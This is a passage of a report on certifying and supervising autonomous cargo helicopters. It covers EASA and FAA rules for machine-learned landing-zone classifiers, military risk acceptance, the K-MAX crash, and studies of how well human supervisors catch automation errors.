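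Nobody can write the same chain for a neural network that recognises mud. Developers collect labelled images of firm and soft ground, and training adjusts perhaps millions of numerical weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels, but no single weight is responsible for recognising mud. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, have worked on the problem together since 2019. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), says the design that the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

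Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks, because the program that runs one is largely a short loop of multiplications and additions. A handful of images may execute every statement in it, so developers could report complete coverage without ever having shown the network unsafe landing terrain such as a bog.

Machine learning also doesn't fit the division between failure rates for hardware and rigour for software. A classifier with no programming mistakes can still misjudge one muddy field in 100. Engineers have to include that error rate in the safety calculation, much as they would a pump's failure rate, although the classifier's errors cluster in wet weather and the pump's failures don't. SAE International and EUROCAE accept this, and describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error.

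### What EASA would ask of a landing-zone classifier

The most detailed answer so far is the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on artificial intelligence, published in March 2024. It sets objectives for companies that want to use learned components. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA's rules do not cover military aircraft, but they would matter for Airbus's U145, which is also meant for civil customers.

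The paper sorts systems by how much authority the human user keeps. Applied to the choice of a landing zone, the levels would look roughly like this:

| What the software does | EASA level |
|---|---|
| Marks steep or wet ground on the pilot's map | 1A |
| Offers touchdown points, and the pilot picks one | 1B |
| Picks a point and flies to it, while a person can check and cancel every choice | 2A |
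| Picks a point and lands, while a person monitors it and can intervene | 2B |
| Lands by itself, and a person can override it when an alert sounds | 3A |
| Lands with nobody able to intervene | 3B |

The Army Black Hawk that hovered in 2022 until its pilot chose a landing point would be at EASA's level 1B. An uncrewed cargo helicopter is harder to place because each system has one fixed level, based on the most it can do. A helicopter that normally lands under supervision but may finish a landing alone after its link fails probably belongs at level 3B, and EASA tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level.

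The second issue covers only levels 1 and 2. A company could stay within those levels by making the helicopter abort every landing when the link drops. But a direct radio link often drops as the helicopter descends towards the platoon, so this rule would cancel many deliveries that were going well.

For the levels it covers, the paper requires a company to write down the conditions in which the system will work, including how they depend on one another, and to collect training and test data that represent them. A classifier meant for eight kinds of surface, three degrees of wetness, four kinds of light and three heights of vegetation would have 288 combinations of conditions, and testing 300 sites for each would take 86,400 sites. The company could drop combinations that never occur, such as tall grass on a paved road, but it would still need far more sites than the published helicopter tests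 used. The company must also describe degraded operation, such as flying with a dusty camera. The model must be frozen at approval, so a helicopter could not keep learning from its own landings.

EASA released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds level 3, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and covers more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). An unsigned online summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a provision that would lower a system's assurance level by one if the system made operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. If that summary is right, a classifier whose errors could kill soldiers beside the landing zone would not qualify for this reduction.

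Binding rules are further away. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would not yet apply to a helicopter that lands without supervision. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general specifications to the rules for each field of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025). EASA's account of its recent work, presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, lists the first proposal but not the second (EASA, 2026).

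According to that account, an AI tool used on the ground may also need no approval of its own if people independently check everything it produces. Planners could therefore use such a tool to suggest alternate landing zones from satellite images, as long as somebody checked each zone before loading it into the helicopter. Without those checks, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk.

### ED-324 and the FAA's roadmap

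The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is meant to fit between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software. The draft that the two bodies presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It does not cover human factors or information security, and a company could not use it for a component that needs an assurance level higher than C.

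Because of that limit, the draft standard would require a landing-zone classifier to have a level A partner that independently catches its mistakes wherever a wrong answer could kill someone. For slope, engineers can build a conventional level A check with a fixed maximum slope. That check can't detect mud, so the partner for mud would have to be something like a contact test that detects a sinking skid while the rotor still carries most of the weight, or a rule that restricts landings to ground a person has surveyed. Without such a partner, the classifier is the only protection against soft ground, and the draft standard doesn't apply to it.

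The limit is a reasonable precaution for a first edition, but it excludes the task that makes these helicopters new. It still permits the cautious design described earlier, in which the classifier can only add to the rejections made by conventional checks.

The committee first aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from one ballot. In late October, the European working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The examples of how to apply the standard and a study of what reinforcement learning would need were due in June 2027.

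The FAA has set out principles rather than requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, favours working within existing aviation rules, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards such as ED-324. It separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. A landing-zone classifier that has finished learning would be in the first group, which is easier to assure, but the roadmap does not specify what error rate or how many test sites would satisfy the FAA. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project that ended in 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

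At the end of 2026, a civil applicant would have to negotiate the requirements for a learned landing-zone classifier case by case. A company can avoid most of this negotiation by using hand-written rules instead, as the Little Bird team did, but it would lose the classifier's ability to recognise mud or tell grass from wire.

### Civil rules for a full-size uncrewed aircraft

Part 108, the best-known new American rule for drones, will almost certainly not cover these helicopters. It is meant to allow routine flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight, most of which now require a waiver or exemption. The FAA's proposal, published in August 2025, would apply to uncrewed aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly below 400 feet, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

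The 1,320-pound limit includes the payload, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The Marine Corps' MARV-EL programme requires a payload of at least 1,300 pounds, which would leave 20 pounds for the helicopter itself. The Turbinetruck's useful load of 1,500 pounds exceeds the limit even without the airframe. Amazon's 82-pound MK30 is well under it.

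Part 108 would also exclude casualty evacuation. The proposal does not allow uncrewed aircraft to carry people, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains.

The Part 108 rule was not yet final in early December 2026. The White House office that reviews federal regulations had held the text since 10 July, and the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The final version was not public, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). A large change in the weight limit looks unlikely, because the Transportation Department's chief of staff said what had been made public was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026).

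The FAA's proposed drone rule would affect cargo helicopters at low altitude. In some circumstances, it would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. A crewed military helicopter that has switched off its broadcasts could then meet a drone whose operator expects the helicopter to give way. The FAA reopened comments on position broadcasting and right of way in January 2026.

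A full-size uncrewed aircraft has to go through ordinary certification or get an exemption. A company that converts an existing model can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to a design the FAA has already certified. For a new uncrewed design, the FAA can assemble a special set of requirements from its existing rules. An experimental certificate permits test flights but not paid deliveries. The operator needs separate approval, and may need exemptions from rules that assume a pilot is aboard.

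Europe classifies uncrewed flights by risk more than by weight. In the "specific" category, an operator assesses the risk of a particular operation and asks its national authority for permission. In the "certified" category, the aircraft itself needs approval, much as a crewed aircraft does. A large helicopter carrying ordinary cargo over almost empty land might qualify for the specific category, while carrying dangerous goods or flying over crowds can place it in the certified one. EASA's *Certified category operations of UAS, certification of UAS and UAM operations* (2019) also addressed the certification of aircraft for the specific category. A draft software standard for that category, ED-356, went out for comment in July 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-356* (2026).

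### An automated Caravan between airports

Ordinary civil approval takes a long time even when the aircraft doesn't have to choose its landing zone. One example is Reliable Robotics, a California company that is automating the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine cargo aeroplane that the FAA certified long ago. The system is designed to taxi, take off, fly between existing airports and land under a remote pilot's supervision. To avoid other aircraft, it combines the company's own radar with the FAA's collision-avoidance software.

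In April 2026, Reliable Robotics said that the FAA had accepted its certification plans and its means of compliance, the methods it will use to show that it meets each rule. This is progress, because a company that starts tests before agreeing on the methods may have to repeat them. The company calls its system "certifiable", but the FAA had not yet certified it and the company was still delivering the evidence.

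Reliable plans to begin with a pilot in the cockpit. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, expects certification of that version in 18 to 24 months and said that approval to move the pilot to the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million and surpasses $1 billion valuation*, which relays an October 2026 TechCrunch report. That would put approval for remote piloting no earlier than late 2029, about six years after the company first flew a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023.

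The FAA is gathering data through a federal pilot programme with eight projects. Reliable's airline plans automated cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. It made a demonstration flight at Albuquerque's airport in October 2026, but the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*.

All three airports have surveyed runways, so Reliable Robotics' system doesn't have to judge whether the ground is soft. The company says the system needs no changes to the runways. A civil cargo helicopter that chose its own landing zone would need everything the Caravan needs, plus an accepted way to show how often it misjudges the ground.

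### Who clears a military helicopter to fly

Aircraft that the armed forces operate for military purposes do not need an FAA airworthiness certificate. In the Army, the airworthiness authority at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama issues an airworthiness release, which sets the operating limits for a particular design. For the Marine Corps and the Navy, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) issues a flight clearance. Either approval can cover a single test flight in closed airspace or regular service, so describing an aircraft as "cleared" is not very informative unless the limits are also given. The services still need the FAA's agreement to fly an uncrewed helicopter in most shared civil airspace.

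Engineers in all the services use MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of airworthiness criteria for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Its subjects include structures, engines, flight controls, avionics, electrical systems, software, maintenance and system safety, and it pairs each criterion with a standard and ways to show compliance. Engineers select the criteria that apply to each aircraft and adjust them. The result can be as strict as a civil certification basis, but the handbook is guidance, and much depends on what the engineers and the programme agree to.

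If an aircraft falls short of a criterion, its engineers can describe the remaining risk and ask an official to accept it. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades a mishap's severity from catastrophic to negligible and its probability over the life of an item from frequent to improbable. A mishap is catastrophic if it kills someone or costs $10 million or more. Losing an empty $12 million helicopter is therefore catastrophic even if nobody is near, while losing a $3 million one is graded one level lower.

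The soft meadow example shows how this differs from the civil method. A test with no failures on 300 unsafe sites is consistent with a bad landing in up to 1 of 5,000 deliveries. At that rate, a helicopter that makes 2,000 deliveries in its life could have a 33 percent chance of landing on unsafe ground at least once. The standard's example scale calls any probability above 10 percent "frequent", and a frequent catastrophic mishap is a high risk.

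A civil authority would refuse the aircraft at that point. Under Pentagon policy, the service's top acquisition official may accept a high risk if a representative of the users agrees first. The head of a group of programmes may accept a serious risk, also with the users' agreement, and a programme manager a medium or low one. To lower the meadow risk from high to serious, the chance of a bad landing would have to fall below one in 1,000 over the helicopter's life, or about one in 2 million per delivery. At one landing per flight hour, that is still 500 times the civil limit for a catastrophic failure.

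A field commander separately decides whether a particular mission is worth the remaining risk. The commander normally has to stay within the limits of the release or clearance, but can send a helicopter to a platoon that is running out of ammunition even if a civil operator would avoid landing in that clearing.

### The argument over accepted risk

The best argument for this latitude is that if the uncrewed flight is refused, somebody else has to face the danger of carrying the cargo. Suppose enemy fire brings down one crewed helicopter in 500 on a route and kills all four people aboard. Suppose also that an uncrewed helicopter crashes on one landing in 200, and one such crash in 20 kills a soldier nearby. In 1,000 deliveries, the crewed flights would kill eight people on average and the uncrewed flights 0.25, so a civil limit that grounded the uncrewed helicopter as unreliable would lead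 to more deaths.

On a peacetime exercise, the comparison reverses. If a crewed helicopter has one fatal crash in 100,000 flights, again with four deaths, 1,000 deliveries would cause an average of 0.04 deaths, and the uncrewed helicopter would be about six times as deadly. These numbers are invented, but because the safer choice can depend on the mission, an official should accept the risk for a stated kind of mission instead of for the aircraft in general.

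Early use also produces evidence that a test range can't. Military Times quoted Lieutenant Colonel Ben Link on the Marine Corps' plans for 2027: "We will fight with prototypes and rapidly learn." The unmanned K-MAX moved cargo in Afghanistan for more than two years under military approval. It would probably have delivered nothing there if the Marines had waited for a civil certificate for uncrewed flight.

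There are two objections to having an official accept the risk. First, if the services have no more data than the public on how often the software accepts an unsafe landing zone, the official is accepting a guess, which a risk matrix can make look like a measurement. Second, the official accepts a risk that other people bear. A user representative speaks for soldiers in general, but the platoon beside the landing zone may never learn how often the software makes mistakes, and nearby villagers have no representative.

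Programme managers also have reasons to accept medium risks readily, because they are responsible for cost and schedule, and delays in acceptance hurt both. An exception that made sense for an emergency delivery can remain in force during routine training because nobody has to renew it. It would help if acceptances expired after a set period and after any software update, since one update caused problems with Amazon's drones.

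This latitude seems justified when the alternative is exposing a crew or convoy to enemy fire, provided that someone has measured the error rate. It is much harder to justify for routine domestic flights, where the military services could collect the missing evidence at low risk and have little reason to hurry.

### What the developers claim and what they hold

Near Earth Autonomy says that Captain, the autonomy software in its converted Black Hawk, is designed to meet certification standards under existing aviation safety rules, according to FlightGlobal. This may be true of how the company develops its software, but the existing rules have no agreed method for certifying a landing-zone classifier built with machine learning. The claim is therefore strongest if Captain judges the ground using rules written by engineers. The company has announced test flights with safety pilots, but not a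 civil certificate or an Army release for regular flights without a crew.

Sikorsky needed permission to fly its demonstrator with nobody aboard. The other helicopters in these programmes have at most test flights on the public record.

No cargo helicopter in these programmes has publicly reported civil or military approval to choose and land on unprepared ground in regular service with nobody aboard. Garmin Autoland is FAA-certified, but it lands only on surveyed runways.

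## What human supervisors can and cannot do

On the evening of 5 June 2013, Marines and Lockheed Martin contractors sent an unmanned K-MAX helicopter, with 2,000 pounds of food in a net beneath it, from a main base in Afghanistan's Helmand province to a smaller outpost. A Marine lieutenant commanded the mission and the contractors operated the helicopter remotely. They expected a 15 mph headwind at the outpost, but the helicopter met a tailwind and the load began to swing. The operators tried to turn the nose into the wind, but the swinging grew worse until the $11.1 million helicopter crashed on the landing zone and its tail caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

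UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan* reprints a Washington Post account of the Marine Corps' investigation report, which the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. The investigators concluded that the crash was preventable and that the remote operators at Camp Bastion had intervened too late. They also found that Americans near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the operators that the helicopter was out of control. Those near the landing zone were in the best position to notice the wind and the swinging load, but they could not change the helicopter's course.

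A remote operator may react too slowly to steady a swinging load. On a line of length L, the load completes one cycle every 2π√(L/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For example, a cycle takes about 8 seconds on a 15 m line. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 4 seconds in this case, pushes the load the wrong way and makes it swing harder. An operator can easily take that long to notice the swing on a screen, choose a response and send it.

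### Who was responsible for the K-MAX crash

Soon after the K-MAX crash, Marine spokesman Captain Matthew Beers ruled out pilot error because the helicopter had been flying autonomously, according to Asian Defence News (2013). AMA's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) repeated this and questioned the safety of aircraft with no human pilot to intervene. A later history by Aeronaut.media still says the investigation found no definitive cause and ruled out operator error.

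The helicopter was steering itself in "autonomous mode", but that doesn't determine who had to watch the flight and step in. The operators tried to step in when the load began to swing, but failed. The investigators also blamed the helicopter's "insufficient programming", which left it unable to recover by itself. They recommended training crews to respond to a swinging load, so the operators may have had little practice at it.

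The designers of a control station share some responsibility for what its operators fail to do. In July 2012, after the first K-MAX deployment, its officer in charge said the interface was too simple, according to NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*. The designers had meant it for an untrained Marine, but the trained operators could have handled much more control. The detachment kept the interface simple to test the original concept. The detachment also reported having no remote "kill switch" to turn the helicopter off. The published account of the crash mentions neither problem.

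Military investigations of crewed crashes also look beyond the pilot. In May 2015, an MV-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed in a dust cloud in Hawaii, killing two Marines. U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *Osprey Mishap Investigation Completed* (2015) lists pilot performance and an improper survey of the landing zone as the main factors, and says the pilots broke no regulations. *Billows of Dust, a Sudden 'Pop' and an Osprey Falls* (2016) reports that the investigators still recommended disciplinary or administrative action against the pilots, some of the aircrew and a lieutenant colonel in the squadron.

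It is reasonable to hold someone responsible for a bad landing only if they could have noticed the danger, had a command that would have prevented the landing, and had time to use it. On a cargo flight, few people meet all three conditions.

### What each person can see and command

| Person | Can see | Can command | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester at the landing zone | Ground, wind and people, but perhaps not the aircraft's map | Destination, no-fly zones, perhaps an abort | Minutes before arrival, seconds during landing |
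| Remote supervisor | The aircraft's map, images and warnings | A new route, a hold, another site or an abort | Seconds, minus the link delay |
| Safety pilot | Ground and instruments, and can feel the aircraft move | Everything, through the controls | A second or two |
| Commander | Forecast, enemy reports and test results | Whether to fly, and within what limits | Hours or days before the flight |

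The commander accepts the remaining risk before take-off, and usually can't affect the landing itself.

The requester needs little training to operate the equipment. In the final demonstrations of the Navy's AACUS landing system, a Marine with 15 minutes of training directed a UH-1 Huey from a tablet, Aerospace America reported. The Marine added a no-fly zone at the last moment and the helicopter chose a different landing site, according to Military Embedded Systems. The National Guard sergeant who directed Sikorsky's Black Hawk in 2025 trained for less than an hour, according to Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). Army Recognition's *Non-Pilot U.S. Army Sergeant Flies Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter* reports that he completed a 70-nautical-mile resupply mission.

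A person can learn which buttons to press in an hour, but not how a loaded helicopter behaves in a tailwind or how much room its tail rotor needs. The requester can still contribute a great deal if asked, because anyone can report that the ground is wet or that the wind has changed.

During the first K-MAX deployment, several people controlled the helicopter in turn. FlightGlobal reported that one Marine started it from the cockpit, switched control to a second Marine at the base and climbed out. The second Marine pressed a button to send it off. As it neared the outpost, Marines there watched it through night-vision goggles, took over control and positioned the load with a device like a video-game controller, while the autopilot moved the flight controls. This let someone who could see the load direct the helicopter, but on the flight that crashed, the operators at Camp Bastion depended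 on reports from the landing zone.

During a handover, two people may each think the other is in charge. In September 2026, a team more than 20 km from the main test site took control of Airbus's MQ-72C, flew it through several autonomous manoeuvres and handed it back, Seapower Magazine reported. Operators can command the aircraft from a ground station or a Samsung tablet, and have done so from up to 70 miles away, according to TechRadar's *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters*. Somebody must still be in charge if the link fails halfway through a handover, and a simple rule is that the old controller keeps control until the new one confirms taking it.

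### Approval, veto or notification

Designers can give the supervisor three kinds of authority over the landing zone. Under approval, the helicopter lands only if the supervisor says yes. Under veto, it lands unless the supervisor says no. Under notification, it lands and the supervisor finds out afterwards. Approval and veto differ only when the supervisor doesn't answer in time, in which case the helicopter lands under veto but not under approval.

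Suppose the software proposes 1,000 landings, five of them on unsafe ground. The supervisor can't answer in time for 20% of the proposals because the link has dropped or another aircraft needs attention. When the supervisor does answer, they reject half of the unsafe sites and none of the safe ones.

| Arrangement | Landings on unsafe ground | Safe landings cancelled because no answer came |
|---|---|---|
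| Approval | 2 | 199 |
| Veto | 3 | 0 |
| Notification | 5 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, approval prevents one more bad landing than veto does, but it cancels 199 good deliveries. That may be a sensible trade on a training range, where a cancelled delivery wastes only fuel, but it is harder to justify if the platoon has run out of ammunition.

The comparison between requiring a supervisor's approval and allowing a veto changes if silence is itself a sign of danger. Enemy jamming can cut the link at the same landing zones where troops have moved since the flight began. An approval rule then cancels the landings that most need a second opinion, while a veto rule lets the helicopter continue unsupervised. Under a veto rule, the aircraft should therefore confirm that its link works and that the supervisor has opened the request before continuing without a reply.

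Delay affects both approval and veto. A helicopter on a 6° approach at 40 knots takes about 42 seconds to descend from 300 feet, or longer if it slows down. Suppose the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice a request and 15 to study the image, and the link adds a second each way. A request sent at 300 feet is then answered after 22 seconds, in time for the landing. But if a stump first appears on the map when the helicopter is at 100 feet, only 14 seconds remain. The helicopter then has to hover while it waits, abort, or choose a new touchdown point without asking.

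Requiring approval adds the most work because the supervisor must respond even when the landing is safe. With a veto, the supervisor must examine the same image to do the job properly, but nothing forces them to look. Notification takes almost no effort during the landing and mainly helps prevent future mistakes.

A mixed arrangement could avoid some of these problems. The supervisor would approve two or three exact touchdown points while the helicopter was still high enough for a good link. The software could reject any of them on the way down, but could not add a new one without the supervisor's approval. Approving a general area would give the supervisor less control, since even the Little Bird's developers failed to predict where it would land on an airfield they knew.

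### Judging the ground from a distance

A remote supervisor usually judges the landing zone from the aircraft's own measurements. If still water produces the same lidar return as a level field, the supervisor's map also shows a level field, and the supervisor's approval adds very little protection against the error.

A live camera image gives supervisors limited help in judging slopes and spotting small obstacles. From directly above, a 5° slope makes a patch of ground look only 0.4 percent shorter than level ground, because the cosine of 5° is 0.996, and nobody could notice that difference by eye. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60° view, each pixel covers about 16 cm of ground at a distance of 300 m, so a 15 cm stump fills a single pixel. At 100 m, the stump is about three pixels wide, but compressing the video for a satellite link can remove even that detail.

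Remote crews of ordinary drones have long been unable to sense everything a pilot on board could. A Washington Post analysis of military drone accidents, carried by the Daily Herald, found that cameras and sensors could not fully replace a pilot's eyes, ears and nose in the cockpit, and that remote pilots often made mistakes during landings.

A supervisor adds most when he or she has information that doesn't come from the same lidar:

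- a report from someone who has walked the ground, pushed a heel into the soil and measured the slope with a phone
- the wind at ground level, from smoke or a hand-held meter
- camera images from two angles, so that the height of objects becomes visible
- satellite images from a wet month and a dry one, which may show that the field floods
- a display of the places where the lidar collected too little data, instead of a map that colours them safe

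The requester can supply the first two by radio in under a minute. Politowicz (2023) describes a similar division of work in NASA's small-drone research, where trained observers keep the aircraft in sight while the operator works from a distance. People on the ground also make mistakes, as the faulty survey before the Osprey crash in Hawaii shows. But if a Marine misjudges a slope, the reason is unlikely to be the same one that caused the lidar's error.

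### What experiments show about attention and trust

In *Mixed-Initiative Control of a Roadable Air Vehicle for Non-Pilots*, Dorneich, Letsu-Dake and colleagues (2015) tested how well people correct landing software for an imaginary vehicle that could drive and fly. The simulator used the flight behaviour of the Unmanned Little Bird and the same kind of software for judging slope and roughness.

Six people with no flight training each made 48 approaches, 16 under each of three arrangements. In one, the person flew and decided whether to land. In another, the software did both and the person could only watch. In the third, the software flew and advised the person, who decided whether to land, and the vehicle aborted if the person didn't answer.

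In each set of 16 landing zones, eight were clear, four had an obstacle and four had ground too soft to land on. The scanner couldn't detect soft ground. The researchers also made it miss one obstacle and report one that didn't exist, so the software was wrong on six of the 16.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Workload, out of 60 | Average landing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.0% | 21.4 | 11.7 m |
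| Software alone | 37.9% | 8.6 | 1.6 m |
| Software flies, person decides | 3.2% | 6.3 | 1.4 m |

Under the shared arrangement, the flying was about as accurate as the software's, and the decisions were nearly as good as the person's. The 3.2 percent error rate corresponds to three mistakes in 95 approaches. The participants corrected every missed obstacle and every false alarm, so each of the three mistakes involved either soft ground or an approach on which the software was right. If all three involved soft ground, the participants landed on one in eight of the soft sites.

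The software also led some participants to delay aborting. When there was an obstacle, participants flying without the software aborted 299 m away on average. With its help they aborted at 163 m, about 10 seconds later at the vehicle's normal speed. Three of the six saw the obstacle themselves but waited to see whether the scanner would detect it. When the scanner missed it, no alarm sounded, and they aborted only after waiting for one, though in the simulator they still had time.

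These results probably overstate how well a remote supervisor would perform. The participants sat in the simulated vehicle, could look out of the window and had a display that let them see through the floor and walls. The researchers had also warned them that the software was imperfect, and its frequent errors would have reminded them of the warning.

People are worse at catching automation's errors when it is usually right and they have other work. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had non-pilots handle two flight tasks by hand while software watched engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the software's reliability stayed constant, people noticed only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability varied, they noticed about four-fifths. They also did well when watching the gauges was their only task. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that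 students with a mostly reliable automated aid responded to 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the same ones. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when working instruments contradicted it.

Neither group consisted of trained remote crews, and training may reduce the effect. Training is unlikely to remove it, because supervisors get less practice at catching unsafe choices as the software improves. If the software chooses an unsafe zone once in 200 landings, someone who reviews ten landings a day sees an unsafe choice about once every 20 working days. At one in 10,000, that becomes once every 1,000 working days, or roughly four years. Airports partly address the same problem among baggage screeners with machines that occasionally insert a false image of a weapon and record whether the screener notices. A control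 station could do the same with recorded images of bad landing zones, provided tests were never mixed up with live requests.

More recent work has focused on giving supervisors better information. Cahigas (2026), in *Development of a Rotorcraft Human-Machine Interface for Automatic Takeoff and Landing Systems*, tested a three-dimensional display for people supervising an Airbus system on unprepared ground. One test pilot and three other aviation experts used a desktop version. During calm parts of the flight, they often previewed the planned path to examine problems they would meet at landing. An unexpected obstacle raised their workload but did not reduce their understanding of the mission. Four people are too few to measure how often a supervisor would miss something, but the result supports sending landing-zone information early. Kaber (2018) noted that little data existed on how much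 particular design guidelines improve an operator's performance or workload.

A second person watching the first may not correct a mistake in time either. The U.S. Air Force's *Officials release MQ-1B accident report* describes an MQ-1B Predator drone that crashed after a student pilot, supervised by instructors, failed to recognise that it was flying too slowly for the conditions.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

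Researchers who study the control of several robots use a simple formula for the largest number one person can manage:

N = (time an aircraft can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If each helicopter can fly for 10 minutes without help and then needs 1 minute of attention, the formula gives 10/1 + 1 = 11 helicopters per supervisor. The supervisor attends to each of the other ten while the eleventh flies alone, then returns to it just in time. This leaves no time to rest, talk to a platoon or deal with a surprise, so 11 is an upper limit. If the supervisor also needs 30 seconds to remember each helicopter's situation, the limit falls to 7.

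The formula doesn't hold for landings because it assumes that the supervisor can choose the order of interventions and keep them apart. A helicopter that needs human judgement can't be left alone during the last minute of a landing, so the formula gives 0/1 + 1 = 1 helicopter per supervisor. If four helicopters arrive together with ammunition, the supervisor can properly examine only one landing zone. The other three helicopters must hover or abort if each landing needs the supervisor's approval, and they land unwatched if the supervisor only has a veto.

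Clashes are common even when nobody plans to land the helicopters together. Suppose n helicopters each land at a random time within a period of T minutes, and each landing needs d minutes of undivided attention. The chance that at least two overlap is:

1 − (1 − (n − 1)d/T)ⁿ

For landings that each need one minute within the same hour, the results are:

| Helicopters | Chance of at least one overlap |
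|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 11 | 87% |

Planners can schedule landings a few minutes apart so that fewer helicopters need the same supervisor at the same time. The schedule fails when fog, jamming or a faulty software update affects every helicopter at once, which is when each one is most likely to need help. A unit could let one person watch several helicopters en route and assign each landing to a separate person, but it would then need enough people to cover its busiest few minutes.

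### Talking to the troops below

FlightGlobal described communication with ground troops as one of the problems Near Earth and Sikorsky still have to solve. Troops need to identify themselves as well as give directions, and any signal can fail, so they use several.

Troops may set off a coloured smoke grenade without naming the colour over the radio. The crew names the colour it sees, and the troops confirm it. An enemy who sets off smoke to lure the helicopter elsewhere would have to guess the right colour. The smoke also shows the wind direction at ground level, which the K-MAX operators needed and didn't have. A camera and fairly simple software could identify the colour in good light and estimate the wind from the smoke's drift. At night, troops may use infrared strobes, which only an infrared-sensitive camera can detect.

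Hand signals are harder to interpret. A soldier may wave to attract attention, to guide the helicopter forward or to send it away, and these signals may differ by only a few movements, which dust or a rifle can partly hide. As a precaution, the software could treat any uncertain signal as an order to abort the landing. Suppose troops signal an abort on 10 of 1,000 landings. If the software recognises 95 percent of these signals and mistakes other movements for an abort on 2 percent of the remaining landings, it will obey nine or ten real signals and make about 20 unnecessary aborts.

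A tablet with buttons for "land", "wait", "abort" and "clear to take off" would be more dependable than spoken radio commands, especially if the helicopter repeated each command back. People can ask what an unclear phrase meant, but software transcribing speech is more likely to make errors when there is gunfire, rotor noise or improvised wording. The requester is close to the helicopter in the final minute, so a short-range signal can still reach it after terrain has blocked the link to base. The system needs a way to cancel a tablet's access, because an enemy who captured one could use it to call in ammunition meant for the platoon.

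Troops on the ground have no pilot to watch, so the helicopter should also use lights or short messages to show whether it is about to land, move or stop its rotor. This matters most when people work underneath it. When troops attach cargo to a hovering crewed helicopter, pilots and a crew chief supervise from aboard. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2013) reports that the Marines did the same job with the K-MAX using remote operators. Without a crew aboard, however, the people under the hook lose someone who can see them directly and stop the movement.

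### What a safety pilot hides

A safety pilot makes testing safer but can also hide what the remote supervisor would have missed. Suppose a load starts to swing, and the safety pilot feels it through the seat and takes over after two seconds. The test team records a successful intervention but doesn't learn whether the supervisor would have noticed the swing on a screen, or whether a command would have arrived in time. If the software recovers before the pilot acts, the team records no takeover, even though the pilot was ready.

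The safety pilot may also do jobs besides flying, such as talking to air traffic control or noticing a strange smell. A flight with no takeovers shows that the software controlled the helicopter under those conditions, but not that the remaining people could do everything else without the safety pilot.

A pilot's presence also affects the remote operators. Terry Fogerty, a Kaman manager, told FlightGlobal that K-MAX operators grew used to having a backup aboard during training. He compared the change in mood once that person walked away to a student pilot's first solo flight. Operators may then intervene earlier than in training because they are nervous, or later because they have learned to expect someone else to act.

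Test teams can get better evidence while a safety pilot is still aboard. They can ask the remote supervisor to make every decision first, over the real link with its real delay, and have the safety pilot act only when a fixed limit is near. Afterwards, they can compare when the supervisor and the pilot noticed each problem, then repeat the dangerous cases over an empty range with nobody in the helicopter.

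Some new designs have no seat for a safety pilot. One is Sikorsky's U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with cargo doors in place of the cockpit, which an operator commands from start-up to shutdown using a tablet. The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the aircraft had entered a flight test programme but had not yet flown, and that its MATRIX software had logged more than 1,000 flight hours on other aircraft. Those hours are useful evidence about the software, but any flown with a pilot aboard can't show how well an operator with a tablet replaces that pilot.

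### When there is no time to ask

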